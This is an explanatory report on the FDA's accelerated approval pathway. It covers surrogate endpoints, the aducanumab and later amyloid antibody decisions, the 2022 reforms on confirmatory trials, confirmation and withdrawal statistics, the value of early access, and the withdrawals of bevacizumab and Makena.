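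The size of the effect matters too, and this caused one of the sharpest disputes. In 2016 the FDA gave accelerated approval, over strong internal objections, to eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which boys lose the ability to walk because their muscles lack the protein dystrophin. People with a milder form of the disease typically have 10 to 50 per cent of the normal amount. Senior FDA staff thought that a drug would need to raise dystrophin to at least 10 per cent to be reasonably likely to help. Eteplirsen raised it to less than 1 per cent, and patients did no better on a walking test. The biological argument for dystrophin was good, but it applied to much larger amounts of the protein.

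The FDA's draft also rules out accelerated approval if nobody could feasibly complete a confirmatory trial. Otherwise, a company could promise a trial that it had no way to complete.

### Aducanumab and the later amyloid antibodies

The most controversial use of the standard was for aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its manufacturer, Biogen, ran two nearly identical trials that measured how fast patients declined, and stopped both in 2019 after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. In the complete data, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined about 22 per cent more slowly than patients on placebo, but the high dose did not help in the other trial.

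The FDA's advisory committee voted against regular approval of aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, but in June 2021 the agency gave it accelerated approval because the drug cleared amyloid. Three committee members resigned in protest. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. The FDA gave the company until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial of clinical benefit.

A surrogate is useful when outcome data don't exist yet, but Biogen already had outcome data from two trials, and the results conflicted. Critics asked how a fall in amyloid could be reasonably likely to predict a benefit when patients in one of the trials had lost amyloid without benefiting. The FDA replied that, across trials of several antibodies, larger falls in amyloid tended to go with slower decline. This trial-level evidence came from only a few trials, most of which had failed. Two committees of the House of Representatives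 investigated, and their report raised the possibility that the agency had used accelerated approval to get round inadequate clinical evidence.

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, responded by covering antibodies against amyloid only for patients in studies that would collect more evidence. The decision broke with its practice of covering approved drugs without conditions, and started an argument about whether an insurer should demand evidence beyond what the FDA had required.

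After trials of later antibodies, amyloid looks like a better surrogate than it did in 2021. Lecanemab's main trial enrolled 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease. Over 18 months, those on the drug declined 27 per cent more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. In a trial of donanemab with 1,736 people, decline on the same scale was 29 per cent slower, a difference of about 0.7 points. Gantenerumab did not significantly slow decline in either of its two large trials, and it cleared less amyloid than the investigators had expected. These results are consistent with clearing amyloid slowing the disease slightly, and with a drug having to clear most of it to have a visible effect.

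Specialists still disagree about whether patients or families would notice half a point. The antibodies can also cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Scans found swelling in 12.6 per cent of patients on lecanemab and 1.7 per cent of those on placebo. Measuring amyloid doesn't capture this harm, so it can't show whether the drug is worth taking. The later results don't settle whether aducanumab worked. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial early.

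The FDA handled the next two drugs differently. When it gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023, the results of the confirmatory trial were already out, and it converted the approval to a regular one six months later. That same January it refused donanemab accelerated approval because too few patients had taken the drug for a year. It granted donanemab regular approval in July 2024, after the main trial had finished.

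### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress reformed the pathway in December 2022 through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), in response to anger over aducanumab and to confirmatory trials that started late or stalled. The act gave the FDA faster procedures for withdrawing approvals and required companies to show earlier that they are serious about the confirmatory trial.

The FDA must now specify the conditions for the confirmatory trial by the day it approves the drug. These can include the protocol, enrolment targets and a completion date. The agency may also require the trial to be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. If it decides that no later study is needed, it must publish its reasons. Companies must report their progress about every 180 days instead of once a year, as before, and the FDA must publish the information.

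The law does not define "under way". In March 2024, before the FDA had explained the term, it rejected Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab because of the state of enrolment in its confirmatory trials. A Regeneron executive said that the industry needed to know what "well underway" meant, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*

The agency answered in FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft published that January. A trial must meet three tests:

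- It has a target completion date that fits a diligent and timely trial of its kind. In cancer, the median time from accelerated approval to proof of benefit is about three years.
- The company's progress and plans give the FDA enough assurance that the trial will finish on time. The company proposes benchmarks in advance, such as the number of patients enrolled, the number of hospitals taking part, or the share of expected deaths that have already occurred.
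- Enrolment has begun. Patients in a preliminary dose-finding phase generally don't count.

If the FDA requires a trial to be under way and it is not, the agency does not intend to grant accelerated approval until it is. The FDA allows exceptions, for example when a trial of a treatment for an infection cannot start because there is no outbreak. A company studying a very rare disease may also have good reasons for delay.

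A company may be unable to pay for confirmatory trials until its drug is approved. Stealth BioTherapeutics developed elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that weakens the heart and affects fewer than 150 living Americans. It planned to fund its confirmatory trials by selling a priority review voucher, a transferable right to a faster FDA review that it would receive only on approval. If the FDA had required the trials to start before approval, the company would not have had the money to start them. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025, and Stealth had to begin enrolment early in 2026.

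The section of the label that tells doctors what the drug is for must also briefly describe the limits of the drug's usefulness and any doubt about its expected benefit. This requirement predates the 2022 reform. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that for cancer drugs it may be enough to name the surrogate, because doctors know what tumour shrinkage does and doesn't show. For less familiar markers, the company may need to state which benefits are still unproven.

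### Why enrolment falls once a drug is on sale

A patient who joins a randomised trial may be assigned to the control group. Before approval, many patients accept that risk because the trial may be the only way to get the new drug. After approval, their doctor can prescribe it, so fewer patients join and some of those already in the control group leave.

The timing of approval can therefore decide how long the proof takes. Suppose a trial needs 600 patients and enrols 30 a month, and that enrolment falls by three quarters when the drug goes on sale. (These figures are invented.)

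| Approval comes after | Patients enrolled by then | Total time to enrol 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 150 | 65 months |
| 15 months | 450 | 35 months |
| 20 months | 600 | 20 months |

The company in the first row has begun enrolment, as required, but will need another five years after approval to finish it. The FDA may therefore require a company to complete enrolment before approval if the agency expects recruitment to be especially difficult afterwards.

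Companies can also run the confirmatory trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, for whom the drug is not yet approved. This makes recruitment easier, and these patients may benefit more. But the trial does not directly test the use the FDA approved, and survival differences can be harder to detect in patients who are less ill.

### One trial that reports twice

Most accelerated approvals of cancer drugs have relied on single-arm trials, in which every patient gets the drug. Tumours rarely shrink without treatment, so investigators can attribute shrinkage to the drug even without a control group. They can't do the same for survival, because they don't know how long the patients would have lived otherwise. They also struggle to tell whether the drug or the disease caused a serious adverse event.

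In *Clinical Trial Considerations to Support Accelerated Approval of Oncology Therapeutics* (2023), another draft, the FDA prefers randomised trials and describes a design in which one trial supplies the evidence for both accelerated approval and the later test of benefit. Investigators randomise enough patients to detect an effect on survival. They first analyse an early endpoint, such as the share of patients whose tumours shrink, in a preset number of patients. If the result is good enough, the FDA can grant accelerated approval. The same patients stay in the trial until enough deaths or cancer progressions have occurred to test the benefit.

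This design solves most of the enrolment problem if the investigators delay the early analysis until enrolment is nearly complete. Testing two endpoints gives the drug two chances to succeed by luck, so the investigators also have to limit the overall risk of a false positive, for example by allotting 0.1 percentage points of the usual 5 per cent limit to tumour shrinkage and 4.9 to survival.

Sponsors also have to keep the survival data blinded until the planned analysis. If doctors learned early that one group was living longer, they might move patients to the better treatment and spoil the comparison. The FDA can still ask for a summary of deaths while it reviews the early result, to check that the drug isn't shortening lives.

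Approval can weaken the result of a confirmatory trial even after every patient has enrolled, because control patients may switch to the drug when their cancer grows. Survival in the two groups will then look more alike than it would have without switching, and the trial can miss a real benefit.

### Two disappointments in the autumn of 2026

Fidler (2026), in *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*, reported on 28 September that Merck and Daiichi Sankyo had withdrawn their application for accelerated approval of ifinatamab deruxtecan, a drug for small-cell lung cancer that has spread widely. The application relied on the share of patients whose tumours responded in a phase 2 (mid-stage) trial, and the companies withdrew it after the FDA indicated that these results were not sufficient. The agency had been due to decide by 10 October. Several competitors are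 developing drugs that attack the same target, and the two companies lost their lead by withdrawing.

Summit Therapeutics' drug ivonescimab had more evidence behind it, including HARMONi, a randomised phase 3 trial in patients whose lung cancer had a particular mutation. The drug lengthened progression-free survival, but on 15 November Summit announced that the FDA had declined to approve it. A column in BioSpace compares the company's account of the trial with the agency's.

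Median overall survival was 16.8 months with ivonescimab and chemotherapy, against 14 months with placebo and chemotherapy. The hazard ratio was 0.79, but the p-value was 0.057, above the trial's prespecified threshold of 0.0448. The FDA had told Summit that it considered a statistically significant gain in overall survival necessary for approval. It called the gain in progression-free survival "modest" given the drug's toxicity.

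The agency also doubted that the result applied to Americans. Of the 275 progressions or deaths in the main analysis, 257 were in patients enrolled in China. At that point investigators had followed Asian patients for a median of 32.7 months and Western patients for only 9.2. The hazard ratio for death among Western patients fell from 0.98 to 0.76 with longer follow-up, but the later estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.52 to 1.10, included the possibility of no benefit. The FDA recommended a new trial across several regions.

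Ivonescimab and aducanumab raised a similar question, because the FDA already had outcome data for both drugs when it judged the surrogate. It relied on the surrogate for aducanumab despite conflicting outcome data, but gave more weight to survival for ivonescimab, even though the survival result was closer to success than Biogen's two aducanumab trials combined. The diseases and the alternatives available to patients differ, but a company would struggle to predict both decisions from the same rules.

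### Draft guidance and changing officials

Many of the details above come from drafts, which bind neither companies nor the FDA. The statute applies whatever happens to the drafts.

| Subject of the guidance | Issued | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of labels | January 2019 | Final |
| Trial design for cancer drugs | March 2023 | Still a draft on 7 February 2026 |
| Accelerated approval in general | December 2024 | Not final by 5 May 2026 |
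| Whether a confirmatory trial is under way | January 2025 | Still a draft on 20 May 2026 |
| Residual disease in myeloma | January 2026 | Issued as a draft |
| Therapies for individual patients | February 2026 | Issued as a draft |

The dates of the guidance on cancer trials and on trials under way come from the FDA's website, and the date of the general guidance comes from a column in Clinical Leader (2026). According to *Accelerated approval* (Al-Faruque, 2024), the general draft is meant to replace part of a final guidance from 2014. The 2014 guidance predates the reform.

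FDA guidance isn't binding, so much depends on who applies it, and the agency's leadership has changed repeatedly. The 2022 law created a council of senior officials to keep accelerated approval consistent across the agency. FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025* records three meetings that year and 14 new accelerated approvals by 4 December, eight from the cancer centre. It lists Peter Marks and then Richard Pazdur as chair. Marks left the agency in the spring of 2025, and Pazdur announced his retirement that December. Fierce Biotech's *FDA outlines draft policy on MRD, complete response for accelerated approvals* reports that, before the draft came out, leadership changes had cast doubt on whether the agency would accept residual disease as a marker at all.

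In January 2026, FDA leaders who have since left proposed in a medical journal that one trial, instead of two, should be the default for approving any drug. This proposal is separate from the design in which one trial reports twice. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* reports that by the middle of the year, an acting commissioner had written that companies should look for policy in the agency's guidance database, and that an earlier article by the same leaders had not stated FDA policy.

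The same uncertainty applies to rare diseases. In November 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, introduced a "plausible mechanism" pathway for diseases with too few patients for a randomised trial, and a draft guidance followed on 23 February 2026, as Akin's *FDA Announces Draft Guidance for Industry Regarding Accelerated Approval* records. In October 2026 the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, announced a broader Rare Disease Framework Initiative. According to BioSpace, the FDA wants to judge treatments for each disease by the evidence researchers can realistically collect from small numbers of patients, and to apply that approach consistently across its divisions.

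Companies have reason to want consistency. In November 2025 the FDA told uniQure that it could not use a comparison with untreated patients from outside its trial to support its gene therapy for Huntington's disease, although the agency had earlier accepted the plan. The October announcement came with a white paper but no rules. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade group, welcomed it but said its success for cell and gene therapies would depend on which single-arm trials and records of untreated patients later guidance allows. The FDA scheduled a public meeting on the framework for 28 October.

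## How often is the promised benefit confirmed?

By the end of 2021 the FDA had converted exactly half of its 278 accelerated approvals to regular approval. Another 32 had been withdrawn, and 107 were still waiting for a trial to be finished or for the FDA to review one. These counts come from *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (2022), by Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues. The researchers all worked for Amgen, a drug company that uses the pathway, and they judged the programme largely successful.

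The FDA often converts a cancer drug's accelerated approval to regular approval because the drug has improved a surrogate in a second trial. Some drugs have therefore received regular approval without being shown to help patients live longer or better.

### Why the conversion rate depends on the date

The overall figure of one half combines three decades with very different records.

| Approved in | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Pending at end of 2021 | Median years to conversion | Median years to withdrawal |
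|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 52 | 44 | 6 | 2 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| 2002–2011 | 59 | 44 | 12 | 3 | 4.1 | 9.7 |
| 2012–2021 | 167 | 51 | 14 | 102 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

The conversion rate falls from 85 per cent in the first decade to 31 per cent in the last, mostly because the newest approvals have had little time to convert. Of the 107 pending approvals, 77 were less than 3.2 years old, the median time to conversion over the whole period. Excluding pending cases, 139 of 171 approvals (81 per cent) were converted. That figure is probably too high, since a drug whose trial is going badly can stay pending for years. The short times in the last row are also provisional, because they cover only the cases that the FDA and companies settled quickly.

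The mix of diseases also changed. In the first decade, 65 per cent of accelerated approvals were for infectious diseases, mostly HIV, where viral load proved a good marker and trials produced results quickly. In the last decade, 83 per cent were for cancer.

*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 167 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them (61 per cent) to regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still open.

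For diseases other than cancer, much of the older record is about HIV. The FDA gave accelerated approval to 48 non-cancer drugs for 57 uses between 1992 and 2018, and 23 of those uses were for HIV, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*. The FDA's own list, *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025), has 55 entries from January 2022 to June 2025. Ten are for diseases other than cancer, and these are more varied, including Alzheimer's disease, motor neurone disease, and diseases of the liver and kidney. By the end of June 2025 the FDA had converted two of those ten to traditional approval (lecanemab for Alzheimer's disease and sparsentan for a kidney disease), along with five of the 45 for cancer. It is too early to say whether either group will do as well as the HIV drugs.

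### From conversion to longer life

The answer depends heavily on what we count, as one group of drugs shows. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) followed 90 of the 97 accelerated approvals that the FDA granted for cancer between 2012 and 2020, leaving out seven that lacked spending data. They checked the status of each approval at the end of November 2024, at least three years and eleven months after it was granted.

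| Result by November 2024 | Approvals | Share of the 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 51 | 57 per cent |
| Converted on surrogates, longer survival not shown | 26 | 29 per cent |
| Converted, and a randomised trial found longer survival | 25 | 28 per cent |

Fewer than half of the converted drugs had therefore been shown to lengthen life. Naci and colleagues report that 15 of the 26 others had failed to show a survival benefit. The effect on survival was unknown for the remaining 11, either because every trial was single-arm or because too few patients had died. The paper elsewhere gives 11 as the number without a benefit, so this split is less certain than the total of 26. Two drugs still under accelerated approval had also lengthened survival, bringing the number with a confirmed survival benefit to 27 of 90, or 30 per cent.

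A drug that fails to lengthen survival in a trial may still help patients. It may relieve symptoms, or its effect on survival may be hidden because control patients switched to it. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff allowed for the first possibility in a 2024 study in *JAMA* by counting better quality of life as well as longer survival. They studied 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 (63 per cent) to regular approval, ten had been withdrawn and seven were still open. Confirmatory trials had shown that 20 of the 46 drugs (43 per cent) improved survival or quality of life. Even by this broader measure, at least nine of the 29 converted drugs had no demonstrated benefit.

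An earlier review, published in 2019 by Bishal Gyawali, Spencer Hey and Kesselheim, found a lower figure. Of 93 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2017, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for 19, or 20 per cent. The review did not count quality of life, and some of the trials were still running.

### Confirmed on another surrogate

In the 2019 review, the other successful confirmatory trials found improvements in surrogates. For 19 drugs, it was the same surrogate that had supported the original approval, and for 20 more it was a different one.

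These two kinds of confirmation differ in value. If the FDA approves a drug because tumours shrank in a single-arm trial, a second trial with the same result makes us more confident that the drug shrinks tumours, but not that shrinkage helps patients. A randomised trial showing that the drug delays tumour growth is better evidence, because it has a control group and measures how long the effect lasts. It still doesn't show that patients live longer, unless earlier trials have established that delaying growth extends survival in that cancer.

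The FDA can convert a cancer drug's accelerated approval to regular approval without evidence that patients live longer, because its rules allow progression-free survival to support regular approval in some settings. Liu and colleagues examined 48 such conversions. The FDA relied on overall survival for 19, on progression-free survival for 21 and on the share of patients whose tumours responded for seven. It converted the remaining approval despite a negative confirmatory trial.

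The required trials often could not have confirmed a clinical benefit, because they were designed to measure surrogates. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* covers 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017, for which the FDA required 52 confirmatory trials. For 23 of the drugs (61 per cent), every trial used a surrogate as its main endpoint. Only 13 drugs had at least one trial designed to measure a clinical outcome such as survival.

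Drugs that lengthen life also tend to be converted sooner. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports a median time to regular approval of 2.15 years for cancer drugs with a survival benefit and 3.70 years for those without one. Large benefits can be detected with fewer patients and in less time. A study of a recent group of conversions will therefore include a higher share of drugs that lengthen life than the group will eventually contain.

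### Overdue trials

In 2022 the Office of Inspector General, which audits the US health department, examined 104 drugs with incomplete confirmatory trials and found that 35 had trials past their original completion dates, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. Pink Sheet's *OIG Accelerated Approval Report Spotlights Financial Costs Ahead Of Congressional Debate* reports that the office estimated the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials between 2018 and 2021.

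The record looks worse when trials are counted instead of drugs. Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues at Harvard examined 177 confirmatory trials for approvals granted between January 2012 and July 2021 and found that 54 per cent had missed their due date, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. That figure includes trials that finished late.

The Amgen analysis reached a much milder conclusion because it accepted revised deadlines. Of the 30 approvals that had been pending for more than 3.2 years, it classed 22 as on time, but only ten of those were keeping to their original schedule. The other 12 had later dates agreed with the FDA. The remaining eight approvals had missed their deadlines, or their trials had failed to confirm a benefit or proved impractical.

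Companies had various reasons for the new dates. The pandemic had disrupted three trials, and two others depended on results from studies that were also late. In four cancer trials, the disease had progressed in fewer patients than expected. Investigators analyse such trials after a set number of progressions, so a trial takes longer if its patients do well. A delay therefore doesn't always mean that a company has neglected its trial, but whatever the reason, patients have to make decisions without the results.

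FDA officials have argued that very few drugs stay on the market without confirmation, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation*. This is consistent with the figures on late trials, since most trials finish eventually. But a patient with advanced cancer may die before a result that is two years late can help them.

Follow-up studies are also delayed outside accelerated approval. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reported a KFF Health News analysis of all the studies that the FDA requires after approving drugs and medical devices. Hundreds were delayed, some by more than a decade. One was a 300-patient safety study of Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved Tavneos by the regular route in 2021, although some FDA experts objected that there was too little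 safety data. By the autumn of 2025 the company had enrolled 21 patients, and the FDA has since identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused.

The 2022 reforms, which let the FDA require a trial to be under way before approval, are too recent to have had much effect on these figures.

### Approvals with no later test

All the confirmation rates above exclude drugs that received regular approval based on a surrogate. Their manufacturers don't have to verify the benefit, so nobody tracks which of them have.

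Most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogates, according to a July 2026 *JAMA* study described in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. For cancers of the digestive system, *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* counts 60 approvals over about two decades, of which 45 were regular and 15 accelerated, though not all of the regular ones were based on surrogates.

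There is a reasonable case for holding new uses of existing drugs to a lower standard, since doctors already know how the drug behaves in other patients and the evidence is usually stronger than for an accelerated approval. In digestive cancers, 54 of the 67 trials behind the approvals were large and randomised. But Kim and Prasad found that the surrogates behind regular approvals of cancer drugs often lack a strong proven link to survival.

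This makes the comparison between the two routes misleading. The law requires companies to check a drug's benefit after accelerated approval, so critics can point out that only 28 per cent of accelerated cancer approvals led to both conversion to regular approval and proven longer survival. They can't easily produce a comparable figure for regular approvals based on surrogates. A company that dislikes scrutiny therefore has a reason to prefer the regular route, even if the evidence for its marker justifies only the accelerated one.

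### What early access is worth

The case for accelerated approval is that some patients would otherwise die while waiting for a drug. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* roughly estimates the value of speed for a list of cancer drugs by multiplying each drug's survival gain by the number of patients who could take it in a year. Erlotinib adds a median of 0.17 years, or about two months, in one kind of lung cancer. With some 153,000 eligible patients a year in North America, approving it one year earlier could have added about 26,000 years of life. Pertuzumab adds 1.31 years for about 9,100 patients a year with one type of breast cancer, so approving it one year earlier could have added about 12,000 years of life.

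These are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that every eligible patient gets the drug. It also starts from drugs known to work, whereas the FDA has to decide before anyone knows whether a drug works.

Naci and colleagues made a more complete estimate that includes the failures. They used insurance claims to work out how many Medicare patients took each of the 90 drugs during early access, and applied the survival results from the trials. The 179,000 or so patients who took the drugs gained about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, an average of about five months each.

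The gains were very unevenly distributed. Three uses of cancer drugs (nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer) accounted for 68 per cent of the years gained. Forty-one of the 90 approvals produced no gain, and four were associated with a loss. About 31,000 patients took the breast cancer drugs and gained 1,648 years in total, an average of roughly 19 days each.

The breast cancer figure is low partly because the less useful drugs stayed in the early access period longer. Three of the six breast cancer approvals had evidence of longer survival, and the FDA converted those to regular approval after an average of 16 months. The other three took 36 months to settle, so more patients received those drugs.

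Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained, which is above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts often treat as good value. The cost per year of life gained ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

Several assumptions affect the result. Naci and colleagues counted no gain for drugs without survival data, which probably understates the benefit. When a drug had several uses and they could not tell which one a patient's prescription was for, they assumed the use with a survival benefit, which overstates the benefit. When they capped early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost fell to about $179,000 per year of life gained.

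Merck, which sells pembrolizumab, is the source of the claim that accelerated approval brought the drug to patients about three years early. The estimate of 263,000 years of life gained, which Kaltenboeck and colleagues took from another study, is not limited to Medicare patients, and its average gain of three and a half months is lower than the one Naci and colleagues found. Neither figure changes the conclusion that patients gained substantially overall, mostly from a few drugs.

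### What confirmation rate should regulators aim for?

In 2021 Julia Beaver and Richard Pazdur, two senior FDA cancer officials, described drugs that fail to confirm their benefit as an expected downside of faster approval. FDA officials have also argued that if every accelerated approval were confirmed, the standard for granting them would be too high. This is right in principle, because a regulator who approves only near-certain successes will turn away many drugs that would probably have helped.

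The acceptable failure rate depends on how much a working drug helps patients and how much a failed one harms them. Suppose a working drug gives each patient who gets it early a benefit B, and a drug that doesn't work does each patient harm C, through side effects or by displacing a better treatment. If the drug works with probability p, early approval helps on balance when pB > (1 − p)C, or when p > C / (B + C).

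This assumes that drugs that work and drugs that fail spend the same time in the early access period. In practice failures have stayed longer. Let S be the median time to conversion and F the median time to withdrawal. If the same number of patients take the drug each year, the minimum probability becomes

p = CF / (BS + CF)

The next table combines invented values for benefit and harm with the real median times for the last two decades of approvals. In both rows, a drug that works adds four months of life.

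| Harm from a drug that fails | Minimum if S and F are equal | With 2002–2011 times | With 2012–2021 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month of life (no other treatment exists) | 20 per cent | 37 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 4 months of life (the drug displaces a good treatment) | 50 per cent | 70 per cent | 60 per cent |

So there is no single correct rate. It can be low where patients have no alternative and should be much higher where they do. Slow withdrawal also raises it considerably, so a regulator that removes failed drugs quickly can afford to take more chances. (The 2012–2021 times will lengthen as the pending cases are settled, so the last column is optimistic.)

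These percentages are the minimum for the least promising drug that the FDA should approve. Most approved drugs should be more promising, so the confirmation rate across all of them should be higher. The rate also has to measure the same kind of benefit as B, which is in months of life. Among the 90 cancer approvals, 57 per cent led to conversion, well above the minimum in the top row of the table, but only 30 per cent had been shown to lengthen life. This 30 per cent is close to the minimum even where patients have no other treatment, although the survival effect of another 37 per cent was still unknown.

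A confirmation rate also counts every success equally, although the estimates of early access show that the benefits can differ greatly. A pathway that confirmed one drug in five could do more good than one that confirmed four in five, if the one drug were as beneficial as pembrolizumab and the four each extended life by only a few days.

The rate also excludes drugs that the FDA turned away. Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew their application for the lung cancer drug ifinatamab deruxtecan. If a later trial shows that the drug lengthens life, none of these counts will include the patients who went without it in the meantime. The FDA would have to follow the drugs it refused as well as those it approved to find out whether its standard is too strict.

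## How is credit taken back when confirmation fails?

When a confirmatory trial fails, the FDA usually asks the company to give up the approval, and the company usually agrees. Only three companies had appealed by April 2026, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, and all three lost. After proposing withdrawal, the FDA took 11 months to withdraw approval of bevacizumab for breast cancer, 30 months for Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, and seven months for Pepaxto, a myeloma drug. Other drugs have stayed on sale for years even though their trials failed or never finished.

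### The FDA's powers

The FDA may withdraw an accelerated approval if the required trial fails to verify the benefit, or if other evidence demonstrates that the drug is "not shown to be safe or effective" in its approved use. Neither ground requires the FDA to prove that the drug is useless or harmful. But withdrawal is discretionary, so a company that has lost the argument about the evidence can still ask the agency to leave the drug on sale.

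Under the old procedure, the company could request a public hearing with an advisory committee present, and the commissioner then decided. The 2022 reform replaced the hearing with a written appeal and a meeting with the commissioner or a designee. The designee must have had no part in the proposal and must not work under anyone who did. The FDA must also invite public comments, but it convenes an advisory committee only if the company asks for one and no committee has yet considered the matter.

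| | Bevacizumab | Makena | Pepaxto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | February 2008 | February 2011 | February 2021 |
| Evidence for it | Longer progression-free survival | Fewer births before 37 weeks | Response in 24 per cent of patients |
| FDA proposed withdrawal | December 2010 | October 2020 | July 2023 |
| Final decision | November 2011 | April 2023 | February 2024 |
| Who decided | Commissioner | Commissioner and chief scientist | Commissioner's designee |
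| Last committee vote against the drug | 6 to 0 | 14 to 1 | 14 to 2 |

### Bevacizumab

Bevacizumab, which Genentech sells as Avastin, blocks the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. It was already on the market for another cancer when the FDA approved it for use with paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug, to treat breast cancer that had spread. The trial behind that decision found that adding bevacizumab lengthened median progression-free survival by more than five months, but did not show that patients lived longer.

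Kaltenboeck and colleagues count four later trials of bevacizumab, none of which confirmed a benefit. The drug still delayed tumour growth in some of them, but by much less than in the first trial, and again patients did not live longer. Kaltenboeck and colleagues link the lack of a survival benefit to deaths that the treatment caused.

An advisory committee voted 12 to 1 to remove the breast cancer use, R&D World reported, and the FDA's drug centre then proposed withdrawal. Genentech requested a hearing, which was held over two days in June 2011. The committee again supported removal, this time unanimously, according to ecancer. The FDA accepted written comments until August, and Commissioner Margaret Hamburg announced her decision on 18 November. Most of the 11 months were therefore spent on preparing for the hearing and on the commissioner's deliberations afterwards.

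Genentech had argued that the approval should stand while it was uncertain whether the drug helped. Hamburg rejected this argument. The FDA had taken a risk by approving the drug early, and she called withdrawal "the essential counterpart to accelerated approval," as quoted in FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide)* (2024). If uncertainty were a reason to keep an approval, companies would have an incentive not to resolve it.

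Bevacizumab stayed on the market for other cancers, so doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer. Hamburg encouraged Genentech to look for a subgroup of women who might benefit.

### Makena

The FDA approved Makena, a synthetic form of the hormone progesterone, for women who were expecting one baby and had previously given birth too early. In the supporting trial, which ran from 1999 to 2002, about 37 per cent of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, against 55 per cent on placebo. The trial did not show that more babies survived or that fewer fell seriously ill, and it was not designed to test this. The FDA judged that later births were reasonably likely to mean healthier babies.

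The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women, nearly four times as many as the first trial, and its results came out in 2019. The babies did no better with Makena than with placebo. The drug did not reduce early births either, so the first trial's effect on the marker did not hold up. CAST's drugs, by contrast, changed the marker as intended but harmed patients. Because Makena did not change its marker in the second trial, that trial is little evidence either way on whether the timing of birth is a good surrogate.

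*Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) records how the 30 months were spent. The company asked for a hearing nine days after the drug centre proposed withdrawal, but the FDA took another ten months to grant one. Janet Woodcock, then acting commissioner, stepped aside because she had been involved in the drug's review, so the chief scientist handled the request. Celia Witten, an official from another FDA centre, then spent more than a year settling disputes over documents, recruiting committee members and drafting questions for them. The hearing took place in October 2022, and both sides had until March 2023 to respond to her report. Congress enacted the faster procedure between the hearing and the report but excluded withdrawals already in progress.

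Covis, by then the drug's fifth owner, conceded that the second trial had not verified the benefit, but argued that it had enrolled the wrong women. Most of them lived outside the United States and were at lower risk than the women in the first trial. Covis picked out 87 women at higher risk who appeared to benefit, and offered to restrict the drug to similar women while it ran another trial.

The drug centre had looked for a benefit in many subgroups of the second trial and found none. When it applied one of Covis's analyses to the first trial's data, the claimed pattern did not appear. It also objected to how Covis had defined high risk in an earlier filing. FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) explains that Covis had sorted women partly by how often the placebo patients at their hospital gave birth early, which a doctor can't use to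 decide whom to treat.

The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Premature birth is especially common in minority communities, and Covis said withdrawal would leave women there with no treatment. Many medical and patient organisations supported the company. The drug centre replied that leaving those women with a drug that can cause blood clots and has no demonstrated benefit would be a disservice to them, and one committee member agreed.

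Covis also said that a new trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed on sale, but enrolment usually falls once patients can get a drug without joining a trial. The committee's patient representative said that, if Makena were on the market, she would find a way to get it rather than risk a placebo. The FDA estimated in its hearing slides that another trial would take more than ten years.

The committee voted 15 to 0 that the second trial had not verified Makena's benefit. It voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show the drug to be effective. It then voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on sale during another trial.

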